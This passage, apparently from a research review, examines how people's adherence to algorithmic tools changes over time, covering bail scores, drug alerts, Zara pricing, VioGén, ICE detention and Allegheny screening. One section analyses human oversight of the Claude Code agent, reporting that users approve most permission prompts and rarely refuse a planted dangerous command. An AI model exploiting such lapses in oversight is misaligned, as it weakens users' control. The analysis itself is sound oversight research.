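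The hospital evidence applies only partly to judges and child protection workers. A New York clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. A caseworker in the western county might have seen eight scores a month. Overload from the tool itself is therefore unlikely to explain a decline in the score's effect there, or Kentucky judges' return to money bail.

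The default also differs between drug alerts and bail scores. An alert appears after a doctor has ordered a drug, and dismissing it takes one click and leaves the order in place. A judge has to make a decision in every bail case and sees the score before deciding. Doctors can also recognize many false allergy alerts immediately, because the record shows that the patient has taken the drug safely, while a judge who detains someone never learns whether the score was right about that person.

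AI tools for medical imaging are closer to risk scores in this respect. Radiologists have to examine every scan, and software that marks suspicious areas informs a judgement they already have to make. The main long-term worry may therefore be that radiologists rely on the software too much, rather than too little, and lose skill at reading scans unaided. A decline in response to sepsis alerts would be a poor guide to how radiologists' use of this software changes.

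Physicians responded less over time to UCLA's depression alert even though it never interrupted them, so interruption alone does not account for alert fatigue. The decline followed a rise in the number of other alerts. A court or child protection agency that shows staff one score per case could see the same decline if it later adds several more automated prompts to the same screen, even if the original score has not changed.

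## Where has adherence risen, or stayed almost total?

At the fashion chain Zara, managers followed a pricing tool's recommendations more often in 2013 than in 2010. Experienced users of an AI coding agent more often let it act without asking than new users do. Spanish officials say that police leave an algorithm's domestic violence risk score unchanged in about 95% of cases. Only the Zara study tracks adherence over several years. The trend in the Spanish figure is unknown, and the coding agent figures compare users with different amounts of experience over a few months.

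### Zara's price recommendations

Zara holds a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides, usually every week, how far to cut the price of each category of clothes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied 374,366 of these decisions about women's clothing, from seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013.

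Zara's tool forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. Zara expected managers to follow it willingly, because a 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% and managers' bonuses already depended on revenue. Managers followed it less than the company had hoped. In winter 2010, managers of countries where Zara owns the stores, who had to use the tool but could override any price, accepted 61% of its recommended prices. Franchise managers, who were free to ignore the tool, accepted 46%.

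Many overrides followed the managers' rule of thumb from before the tool arrived, which was to cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. But the tool would leave clothes unsold if that brought in more money. Its median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

The tool recommended no change so often that a manager who never looked at it and never changed a price would have matched at least half of its recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such matches from cases where the tool changed a manager's mind.

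### What raised adherence, and did it last?

In summer 2011, Zara changed the tool's screen to show managers their revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no measurable effect on franchise managers' adherence. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of own-store managers, which brought the two groups to a similar level.

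The gain lasted through the end of the data. The estimate is an average over the four sales from summer 2012 to winter 2013, and in the last of them the franchises were still close to the own-store countries. In Kentucky, by contrast, the first gain began to shrink almost immediately. However, the Zara data cover only a year and a half after the change, compared with Stevenson's five years of data after the Kentucky law. Average adherence at Zara also stayed below 70%.

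The cause of the rise is less certain than the rise itself, because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once and the only comparison is between two groups of managers who differed in other ways. Own-store managers had also suggested improvements to the screen. If the changes made them follow the tool more too, the 9.5-point estimate is too low.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca reject the idea that the new screen worked simply by reminding franchise managers that the tool existed, because the 2011 change should then have worked too. This is reasonable, though a second reminder might work where the first failed.

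The rise was also uneven. Adherence rose 15 points among franchise managers in the lowest quarter for earlier adherence and fell almost 5 points among those in the highest. Some of this would have happened without any change to the screen, because people with unusually low or high rates in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next, but this tendency cannot explain why the franchise average went up.

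The study also roughly measures time since adoption by counting the sales in which each country's manager had already used the tool. In the simplest model, adherence is 1.3 points higher for each additional sale, or about 8 points over six sales. The estimate rises to 27 points per sale when the model allows for fixed differences between countries and between sales. That is far too large to be a learning effect, since three more sales would add about 80 points. Experience and calendar time increase almost together, so the model probably has little information to separate them. Both estimates suggest that adherence did not fall as managers used the tool more, but neither reliably shows how fast it grew.

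Adherence has been much lower at some other firms. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics retailer whose experts were overriding a new inventory tool more than 80% of the time after a year. There is no earlier count, so we can't tell whether they had followed it more often before then.

### Spain's 95%

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. San Martín Segura (2023) describes it as a police protocol built around a statistical algorithm. The software turns an officer's answers on a form into a risk level, which determines what protection the woman gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), officers occasionally make discreet checks on a woman at the lowest levels. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her house.

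AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept VioGén's automatic risk score in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, reports the same figure. Officials again put the rate at about 95% in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

The later figures may simply repeat the one from 2014, in which case the three matching counts are not good evidence that adherence held steady for a decade. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Eticas (2024) had offered the authorities a free, confidential internal audit and suggested analyzing the system's historical records, but nothing came of the offer, so it had to reconstruct from the outside how VioGén worked. The interior ministry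 could settle the question by publishing the share of scores that officers changed each year. Outsiders would need the same yearly figure to judge adherence to RisCanvi, the tool that scores prisoners' risk in Catalonia.

Even if the 95% figure is reliable, some officers may have disagreed with scores they left unchanged. AlgorithmWatch and The Markup both describe officers' power to change a score as a power to raise it. If officers cannot lower a score, those who think it is too high will appear to agree with it. An officer who is unsure how to answer a question on the form could also choose the answer that leads to a higher score. The records would then show that the officer accepted the tool's assessment.

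Critics have asked whether police oversight is nominal, because some women who received low scores were later harmed. According to ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women scored at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been scored at negligible or low risk.

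These figures show that the tool can miss severe danger, but not how often officers should have overridden it, which depends on what they knew at the time. If officers had good reason to raise the score in only one case in 20, 95% adherence would be right, provided they raised it in those cases. If they had good reason in one case in five, 95% adherence would mean they missed at least three-quarters of those cases.

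### Poland's job centers

Polish job centers used a points score from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people and decide what help they could get, according to GISWatch. HIIG, a German research institute, says staff gathered some of the information in a computer-based interview with preset answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. The score placed each person in one of three profiles, which held 2%, 65% and 33% of the unemployed.

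AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centers said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change.

The software assigned the profile, so staff could follow the tool without agreeing with it. They also had reason to leave a profile unchanged. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, policymakers presented the tool's results as "objective" and frontline officials' assessments as "subjective". An official who changed a profile would have been relying on the kind of judgment that the reform was supposed to replace.

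A very low rate of profile changes in Poland would therefore be weak evidence that officials trusted the tool. The tool's five years of use also don't show that adherence was stable. Officials could have changed more profiles as they saw more poor results, or fewer as they got used to the system, and we would need yearly counts to know which.

### A coding agent that asks for permission

The tools discussed so far produce a score, a price or an alert, whereas Claude Code, an AI agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked users to approve each action by default. Approving an action counts as following the agent, and refusing counts as overriding it. Users can also let it act without asking by turning on full automatic approval.

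Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, which looks like a loss of oversight, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic explains both as a change in how they supervise. New users check each step before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

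This explanation is plausible, but the interruption rate would also rise if users supervised no more closely than before. Suppose a new user wants to stop the agent in 10 of every 100 turns. The user stops five of them by refusing permission and the other five by interrupting, so the interruption rate is 5%. After switching to automatic approval, the same user can stop the agent only by interrupting. If the user now interrupts nine of the 10, the interruption rate rises to 9%, even though the user stops the agent slightly less often.

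In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had received enough help to continue alone in 7%. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching a dangerous action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction even if their habits stayed the same.

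### How much did step-by-step approval protect users?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suggests that many click through by reflex. But most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would have approved most of them too. If users did approve actions without reading them, they lost little protection when they turned the prompts off.

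An experiment gives more direct evidence of poor checking. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles habituation, but within a session rather than over months or years.

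The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users. Still, a refusal rate this low suggests that step-by-step approval can become a formality within a single session. In the same experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of these commands. The experiment did not measure how many dangerous actions experienced users stop by watching the agent and interrupting it, so it cannot confirm that this new form of supervision works better.

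Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The same product's adherence rate can therefore be 97% or 61%, depending on which decisions researchers count. A plan sets the direction of the work, so a user who rejects one avoids many unwanted steps later. This supports Anthropic's view that people can supervise an agent without checking every action.

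### Why the company's figures need care

The February figures on automatic approval and interruption by experience cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such exceptionally heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The figures for users with that much experience also exclude people who distrusted the agent and gave up after ten sessions.

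In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 20 of the other 80 do, the share of users who use automatic approval rises from 20% to 50% without anyone changing their habits. To measure whether individuals change, Anthropic would have to compare the same people's early and late sessions.

The agent originally asked for permission at every step by default, so some of the increase may also reflect users who wanted automatic approval all along but took a while to change the setting. Anthropic itself mentions this possibility.

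In its data on its own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the staff figure counts interventions per session over calendar time and the public figure counts interruptions per turn by level of experience. Because a better agent needs less correction, fewer interventions can be a sign of either good oversight or less oversight.

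Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an article defending a change to its own product, and outsiders cannot inspect the sessions behind the figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how the company let three research groups run their own studies of its usage data in spring 2026. The groups saw only totals by category, and Anthropic's own model had sorted the conversations into those categories. Their early findings concern how people work with the model, how they feel and how much time they save, and do not test the approval figures.

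Later figures will be hard to compare with those from February. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Such rules remove many routine requests, so users decide a different mix of cases. Kentucky's automatic release of some defendants similarly changed the mix of cases behind judges' adherence rates. From August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. A user who joined after that date may let the agent work unprompted from the first session, without having learned to trust it.

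### Why might these cases differ from courts?

One possible explanation is that busy people choose whatever lets them carry on with their work. Adherence would then be high for some tools and low for others, depending on how the choice is set up.

| Setting | Quickest way to carry on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts in hospitals | Dismiss the alert | High override rates, rising in some hospitals |
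| Permission prompts in Claude Code | Approve the action | 97% approval |
| VioGén | Keep the score | About 95% adherence, trend unknown |
| High-risk reports in Allegheny County | Investigate without seeking an exception | Effect lasted at least three years |
| Bail calls in Kentucky | Little difference | Early rise, then decline |

If this is right, repetition makes both doctors and coding agent users stop reading, so doctors override more and coding agent users approve more. The hypothesis fits Zara less well. When own-store managers had one more price category in a product group, they were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, although accepting its price would have been less work that week. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest they were merging categories to have fewer decisions later. Franchise managers with one more category were 1.5 points less likely to override.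 A heavier workload can evidently raise or lower adherence, even to the same tool.

Blame and feedback may matter too. Kentucky's judges risked blame for releasing people and could not learn whether a detention had been necessary. At Zara, a poor price cost money, but managers shared in the gains from a good one and saw the revenue within weeks. These differences might explain why showing managers last year's revenue helped, and why Kentucky's judges had less reason to revise their old habits.

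Raising a woman's risk level is the cautious option, so fear of blame might lead Spanish officers to do it often, and it does not easily explain the Spanish figure. Officers may instead keep the official score because they feel it protects them, or because they know their station cannot guard many more houses. Kentucky's recommendation also gave judges some protection, yet its effect on their decisions faded, so protection from blame is probably not enough on its own to keep adherence high.

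Management pressure also differs between the courts and Zara. Courts generally cannot require judges to follow a recommendation, while own-store managers at Zara had to use the tool and worked alongside one another at headquarters. In 2010 they followed it more than franchise managers did. But franchise managers caught up after 2012 while still free to ignore the tool, so adherence can rise even when use is not required.

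All of this is a hypothesis, because the cases differ in many ways at once. Random assignment could test one difference at a time. Zara could have shown last year's revenue to a randomly chosen half of its franchise managers. Spain's interior ministry could ask officers at some stations to record their own assessment before they see VioGén's score. Those records would also show how often the score changes an officer's assessment, which the 95% figure doesn't measure.

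## How much of the change comes from new staff, altered tools and different cases?

An office's adherence rate can rise or fall even if none of its staff change their habits. New staff may follow the tool more often than the people they replace, the agency may revise the tool, or a new law may change which cases come in. The clearest example of a tool change comes from US immigration detention, where officials revised a risk tool until it almost never recommended anything officers would refuse. Staff changes seem to matter less, at least in Allegheny County, where screeners who joined after the county adopted its risk score respond to it a little more strongly than longer-serving colleagues. The difference is too small for turnover to change the county's average much.

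### Splitting a change into parts

An overall adherence rate is a weighted average of the rates in smaller groups:

A = s<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub>a<sub>3</sub> + …

Here *A* is the overall rate, each *s* is a group's share of all decisions, and each *a* is that group's adherence rate. A group can be a set of staff, a type of case or a combination of the two, such as new judges in burglary cases. The overall rate changes if any *a* changes, but also if only the shares change.

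In this invented office, veterans worked there before the tool arrived and newcomers joined later.

| Group | Share of decisions, year 1 | Adherence, year 1 | Share of decisions, year 5 | Adherence, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 100% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Newcomers | 0% | – | 50% | 80% |
| Whole office | 100% | 60% | 100% | 65% |

The veterans follow the tool 10 points less often than they did, but the newcomers have raised the office's overall rate by 5 points. That rise could be mistaken for growing acceptance of the tool.

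The size of each part depends on the order of the calculation. If newcomers replace half of the veterans before anyone's habits change, the rate rises by 10 points, and the remaining veterans' decline then lowers it by 5. If the veterans' decline comes first, it lowers the rate by 10 points, and the newcomers then raise it by 15. Both calculations end at 65%. A common compromise is to average the two results for each part, which gives −7.5 points for changed habits and +12.5 for changed staff.

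Even the decline in the veterans' average adherence might have occurred because some of them left, without any individual changing. Suppose half of the original veterans followed the tool in 70% of cases every year and the other half in 50%. If everyone in the 70% group retires, the veterans' average falls from 60% to 50%.

Researchers need to calculate the effect of a revised tool separately, because the revision changes which decisions count as following its recommendations. They can take the last decisions made under the old version and check how many match what the new version would have recommended. If 60% matched the old version and 67% would have matched the new one, 7 points of any later rise come from the tool alone, since nobody had seen the new recommendations when they made those decisions.

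### Screeners who joined after the tool

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared Allegheny's call screeners by when they started the job. They studied 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019, excluding those where staff had no choice about whether to investigate. The last column shows how much the chance of screening in a report rose with each point on the 20-point risk score, after adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor.

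| Group | Screeners | Share of reports | Rise per score point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked there before the tool | 11 | 41% | 0.8 points |
| Started after the tool | 16 | 34% | 1.1 points |
| Temporary staff | 49 | 25% | 0.7 points |

Veterans were about 8 percentage points more likely to screen in a report scored 15 than an otherwise similar one scored 5, and later hires were about 11 percentage points more likely. The comparison involves only 27 people, and the true difference between the groups per score point could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice the estimate.

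Later hires' decisions tracked the score more closely, but their adherence rate was not necessarily higher. They screened in fewer reports than veterans at every score, by about 10 percentage points at the bottom of the scale and about 4 at the top. So they agreed with the tool more often about low-scoring reports and less often about high-scoring ones. Among reports where the score made investigation the default, staff screened in 63% between December 2016 and July 2018. When the score was displayed correctly, such reports were about 11 percentage points less likely to be screened in if later hires handled them than if veterans did, though this estimate is of borderline statistical significance. An agency that measured adherence only in high-risk reports might conclude that its veterans followed the tool more.

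### Experience or hiring date?

Veterans had more years in the job than later hires and had also learned it without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova cannot separate the effects of these two differences, because the same 11 people had both.

The temporary staff handled an average of about 150 reports each over three years, yet they responded to the score about as much as the veterans did. This suggests that inexperience alone does not make people rely heavily on the score. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may have used the score too rarely for it to influence them much, while veterans may have given more weight to their own judgment, but could not test either idea.

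A plausible reason the veterans responded less to the score is that they had learned the job without one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that the county wanted the score to condense hundreds of pieces of administrative data that staff found hard to use systematically. Someone who had spent years searching those records by hand would learn less from a summary of them.

Supervisors also told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners. The average score was nearly the same for veterans (13.3) and later hires (13.0), but a complex case need not have a high score. If veterans handled more reports with details from the caller that the model could not use, their decisions would follow the score less closely even if they trusted it as much as later hires did.

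Data from later years could help separate the explanations. A screener hired in 2017 would by now have as much experience as some of the veterans had then, but would never have screened calls without a score. This screener should have come to resemble the veterans if experience weakens people's response to the score, but should still differ from them if the difference comes from habits formed before the tool arrived. The published results combine all three years, so they do not show whether either group was changing.

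### How far could turnover move the average?

A rough calculation from the Allegheny estimates suggests that replacing every veteran in the office would have changed screening only slightly. If later hires had taken over all of the veterans' reports and behaved like the 16 in the study, the average difference in screen-in rates between reports 10 score points apart would have grown from about 9 percentage points to about 10, and the overall screen-in rate would have fallen by about 2 percentage points.

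Turnover could matter more in courts, because judges differ so much from one another. In Virginia, individual judges gave alternative sentences to anywhere from 7% to 85% of low-risk offenders. But turnover alone could explain Kentucky's decline, in which release without money bail fell by more than 6 percentage points from its peak, only if new judges were much less likely to release people than the judges they replaced. If new judges had taken over a quarter of the cases by January 2016, they would have had to release people 26 points less often to cause a 6.5-point fall on their own. A difference of 8 points would account for 2 points of the fall.

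Lapsed training would affect the average in a similar way. When an agency stops its training sessions, people who join later miss them, like the new Virginia judges who saw only two slides about the tool. The rate would then drift as these people took over more of the cases, while trained staff could carry on as before. If the agency instead lost a manager who had championed the tool, everyone would lose that encouragement at once. The same individuals might then start to follow the tool less, so the manager's departure would cause a within-person change.

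### When Allegheny repaired its tool

Until February 2019, a fault in Allegheny's software caused it to read some facts about a family's history as zero, so the displayed score was often too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct facts in the county's records. When similar reports had the same displayed score, screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in those whose score should have been higher. Veterans, later hires and temporary staff all compensated to about the same degree.

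Cheng and Chouldechova analyzed the periods before and after the repair separately, for reports about Black and White children. Each additional score point raised the chance of screening in by about 0.6 percentage points from December 2016 to July 2018, and by 1.9 percentage points from February to December 2019. Someone who didn't know about the fault could easily conclude that staff had come to trust the tool three times as much.

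Much of this increase probably came from the repair. When Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for whether each displayed score was too high, too low or correct, the earlier figure doubled to 1.2 points, which removes about half of the apparent growth. They did not adjust for the size of the errors, which could explain some of the rest. The county had also updated its model shortly before the repair, and staff may have relied on the score more, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

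### Immigration officials changed the recommendations

In Allegheny, agreement rose because the county corrected an error. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people for immigration violations, changed its tool in ways that made disagreement less likely. The tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, was meant to limit detention to people who might flee or endanger others. ICE began testing it in 2012 and was using it nationwide by early 2013, for several hundred thousand decisions a year.

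The tool combines database records with an officer's interview to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It originally used these ratings to produce one of four results: release, detention with the option of release on bond (a payment to leave custody), detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". The officer recorded whether they agreed, and a supervisor made the final decision.

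For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. They found 19 versions and conclude that officials modified the tool to reduce how often supervisors overrode it. Officials raised the scores for some offenses and moved the boundaries between risk levels, so some people who would once have been rated low-risk were rated medium-risk. A medium rating on both scales at first led to "supervisor to determine" but later to detention without bond.

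The table combines dates from Evans and Koulish with those in a follow-up article, Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | ICE changed the severity levels of crimes and the points they carried |
| February 2015 | ICE changed them again and replaced most flight-risk factors with the date of entry |
| 2015 | ICE stopped recommending release on bond |
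| 2017 | ICE stopped recommending release |
| 2019 | ICE detained nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level |

In Evans and Koulish's account, officers' customary use of detention shaped the tool, rather than the reverse. In such a case, agreement is weak evidence of deference. If an agency keeps revising its recommendations to fit what staff already do, adherence can approach 100% even if the tool has never changed a decision.

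Political priorities also influenced the revisions. Evans and Koulish report that the 2015 version matched the Obama administration's policy of prioritizing recent arrivals, and that the 2017 change followed an order from President Trump. They asked ICE for the evidence behind its scoring changes and received nothing that explained the choices. It is therefore hard to say how much of the revision came from officers' overrides and how much from political priorities that happened to favor the same changes.

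The result "supervisor to determine" could also lower the override rate without changing any decisions. A supervisor who wanted to detain someone despite a recommendation for release had to override the tool and give a reason. When the tool left the decision to the supervisor, there was nothing to override. For example, if the tool recommends release for 20 people and supervisors detain 12 of them, that counts as 12 overrides. If a revised version refers those 12 to supervisors, who still detain them, the number of overrides falls to zero.

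### Officers followed the tool too

Changes made in 2017 suggest that the tool may have had some influence of its own, contrary to the evidence so far. On June 5, ICE removed release from the possible recommendations and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions before and after the change and found that releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

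Officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations for release but almost none of its recommendations for detention. After the tool stopped recommending release, they continued to follow detention recommendations at nearly the same rate, even though these now covered people it would once have recommended for release. If officers had simply been ignoring the tool, this change should not have affected their decisions. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the tool's recommendation.

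A hypothetical group of 100 people shows how changes to the tool and changes in decisions can each raise agreement. For simplicity, the example leaves out referrals to supervisors.

| | Before the change | New tool, same decisions | New tool, fewer releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Actually released | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Decisions that match the tool | 85% | 90% | 95% |

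Agreement rises by 5 points without any change in officers' decisions, because there are no longer any release recommendations for them to override. It rises by another 5 points when officers release fewer people. Only the second rise reflects the tool's influence, and an agency that looked only at the 10-point total could not tell the two apart.

The sudden drop in releases is strong evidence that the new version of the tool affected decisions, since gradual trends in arrests or politics would not have halved releases on a single date. But if ICE also gave staff new instructions around that date, the drop would include the effect of those instructions. Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of ICE's changes to the flight-risk scores. ICE officers answer to supervisors, which may explain why they followed the tool more readily than judges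 do.

Early press coverage made the change sound more complete than it was. The headline of ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* omits the cases that the tool still referred to supervisors. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* reported ICE's claim that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, which is hard to reconcile with Koulish and Evans's finding that bond was dropped from the recommendations in 2015. Bond seems to have been rare in practice. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper based on government data, describes people released on bond as outliers who faced very high amounts.

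### Choosing the facts that go into the score

Staff who expect to disagree with a tool's result in a particular case can also enter the facts differently to get the result they want, and the records will then show agreement. Researchers who count overrides would miss this, even if it became more common as staff learned how the scoring worked.

ICE's tool gave officers many opportunities to do this. Databases supplied most of the information about danger to the public, but officers gathered nearly all of the information about flight risk and decided whether a person belonged to a gang. In the first version, a recent traffic charge that had brought someone to ICE's attention was worth 2 points, and a total of up to 4 counted as low risk. If the officer also recorded a gang affiliation, that added 7 points and brought the total to 9, which counted as medium risk.

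Officers also decided whether to record a "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness, pregnancy or being the main caregiver for a child. For the first two years, a recorded vulnerability generally prevented the tool from recommending detention unless the law required it. Koulish and Evans report that only 6% of the people assessed received this designation, and they argue that ICE underused it.

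A low figure could mean that officers left out vulnerabilities to get the recommendation they wanted, but it could also mean that they rushed the interviews or that some people did not tell an immigration officer they were ill or had been abused. ICE warned in its guidance that gay and transgender people might not identify themselves. To detect manipulation, researchers could compare what officers entered with medical records made soon after people arrived in detention. They could also check whether totals cluster just above the boundary between two risk levels, particularly when the last few points came from an officer's own judgment.

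Staff have less room to adjust the inputs to some other tools, so a rise in agreement with those tools is less likely to come from such adjustments. Kentucky's newer tool uses facts from court and police records. In Allegheny, screeners submit the details of a report before they see its score, which depends mostly on information already in the county's records.

### Different cases and different laws

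A change in an agency's cases can move the adherence rate as much as a change in its staff. Suppose judges follow a recommendation for release in 80% of misdemeanor cases and 40% of felony cases. If each type makes up half of the cases, the overall rate is 60%. If police begin to issue citations for many misdemeanors, so that felonies grow to three-quarters of the cases, the rate falls to 50% even though judges treat each type as before.

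Researchers can correct for this by applying each year's rates to the first year's mix of cases. In the example, the corrected rate would stay at 60%. The correction works only for differences that appear in the records. If the felonies that reach court become more violent but keep the same legal label, the corrected rate will still fall, and judges will seem to have become less willing to follow the tool.

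Cases in which staff have no real choice can distort the rate even more. In Allegheny these include reports of abuse, reports of truancy and reports about families already under investigation. Such cases are a large share of immigration detention. Koulish and Evans found that about 18% of people in ICE custody fell under a law that makes detention mandatory, and that almost 55% were in fast-track procedures without a scheduled hearing before an immigration judge. The tool assigned most "high" flight-risk ratings automatically because the person was in one of these fast-track procedures.

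If an analyst counts cases where the law requires detention as agreement, the adherence rate will depend on where the agency makes its arrests. Suppose officers always follow the tool in these mandatory cases and follow it in 70% of others. If mandatory cases grow from 40% to 70% of the total, perhaps because of more arrests near the border, the overall rate rises from 82% to 91% even though no officer has become more deferential.

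But changes in the mix of cases cannot explain the outcome that Koulish and Evans describe. By 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone at every risk level, so a shift from low-risk to high-risk people would have made little difference to the detention rate. The earlier revisions strengthen this conclusion because they had moved some people from the low-risk group to the medium one, so those still counted as low-risk should have posed even less danger than the original group.

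New laws can also change how staff decide the same kind of case. New York's 2022 bail amendment may have done this by requiring judges to consider further factors. The change would then appear in the judges' own adherence rates rather than in the mix of cases, and it would look like a loss of trust in the tool. Political pressure can have a similar effect without a new law. *The Human Factor* (2021) reports that political context altered how often ICE officers dissented from their tool's scores. A within-person change therefore shows that the same people are deciding differently, but not necessarily because their opinion of the tool has changed.

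## Why does the same person come to follow a tool more, or less?

People may follow a tool less after they see it fail, or when they fear blame for a lenient decision that goes wrong. They may follow it more if years of reliable service lead them to check it less, or if they lose the skill to do the task without it. The direction probably depends in part on whether the tool's mistakes become obvious without anyone checking. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments, interviews and comparisons over a few months, so it is more useful for explaining why habits change than for measuring how far they change over years.

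### Judges see only some of the mistakes

Judges who form their opinion of the tool from memorable cases will remember mostly its failures. They may later learn that police have again arrested someone they released, but they never find out whether someone they detained would have caused trouble. A released defendant who comes back to court on the right day gives them little to remember.

A small model shows what this could do to adherence. Suppose a tool recommends release for 20 defendants a month and predicts that police would rearrest 10% of them if they all went home. The prediction is exactly right. The judge follows 60% of the recommendations at first. Each rearrest lowers that share by 2 percentage points, and nothing ever raises it. If *T* is the share the judge follows this month, next month's share is

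T<sub>next</sub> = T − 0.02 × (20 × 0.10 × T) = 0.96 × T

In the first month, the judge releases 12 people, police rearrest 1.2 of them on average, and the share falls by 2.4 points. The table shows how this continues and includes two variations.

| Judge and tool | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only rearrests; 10% rearrest rate | 60% | 37% | 23% | 14% |
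| Counts only rearrests; 5% rearrest rate | 60% | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| Compares rearrests with the tool's forecast | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Recommending release only for safer people slows the decline but does not stop it. The judge in the last row expects two rearrests for every 20 releases and sees two, so has no reason to change. The decline in the other rows slows over time because a judge who releases fewer people sees fewer rearrests. But that judge also gets no reason to follow the tool more again, because jailed people who would have been harmless if released never provide evidence in its favor.

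The model also predicts that judges will keep following advice to detain, because mistaken detentions stay hidden. New York City's judges did follow nearly all of the advice against release in violent felony cases, though they may have been strict from the start. Experience could instead raise adherence where people see both good and bad results within weeks, as at Zara.

Angelova and colleagues found no sign that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city got better at overriding the tool with experience, though one would expect them to if they received useful feedback. For 90% of the judges, overriding the tool led to more missed court dates and rearrests than following it would have at the same release rate. Judges with more years on the bench were no more likely to be among the other 10%, although the estimates for individual judges are imprecise.

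### How long does a bad case matter?

The judge who hears about a failed release is often not the one who made the decision. Angelova and colleagues used this to study how 51 judges reacted to a shocking case. They identified each judge's first hearing for a defendant arrested for homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, then tracked the judge's decisions about unrelated defendants.

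Release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The fall was mostly among low-risk defendants, for whom harsh overrides rose by 5.2 points. Judges became 10 points less likely to release nonwhite defendants, while the change for white defendants was close to zero. The stricter decisions did not noticeably reduce misconduct among the defendants they still released, so judges had probably not learned anything useful about risk from the case.

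By the fourth shift, release rates were back to normal. This is a problem for the model above, in which every rearrest has a permanent effect. If judges recover fully from even a shocking case, visible failures would cause a series of dips rather than a long decline. Many ordinary rearrests could still gradually reduce a judge's trust, but the study did not examine them.

The city was also one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool, and judges' release rates still dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Visible failures had evidently not ended the tool's influence there, though there are no yearly estimates to show whether that influence was stronger at first.

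### Do people give up on a tool after seeing it err?

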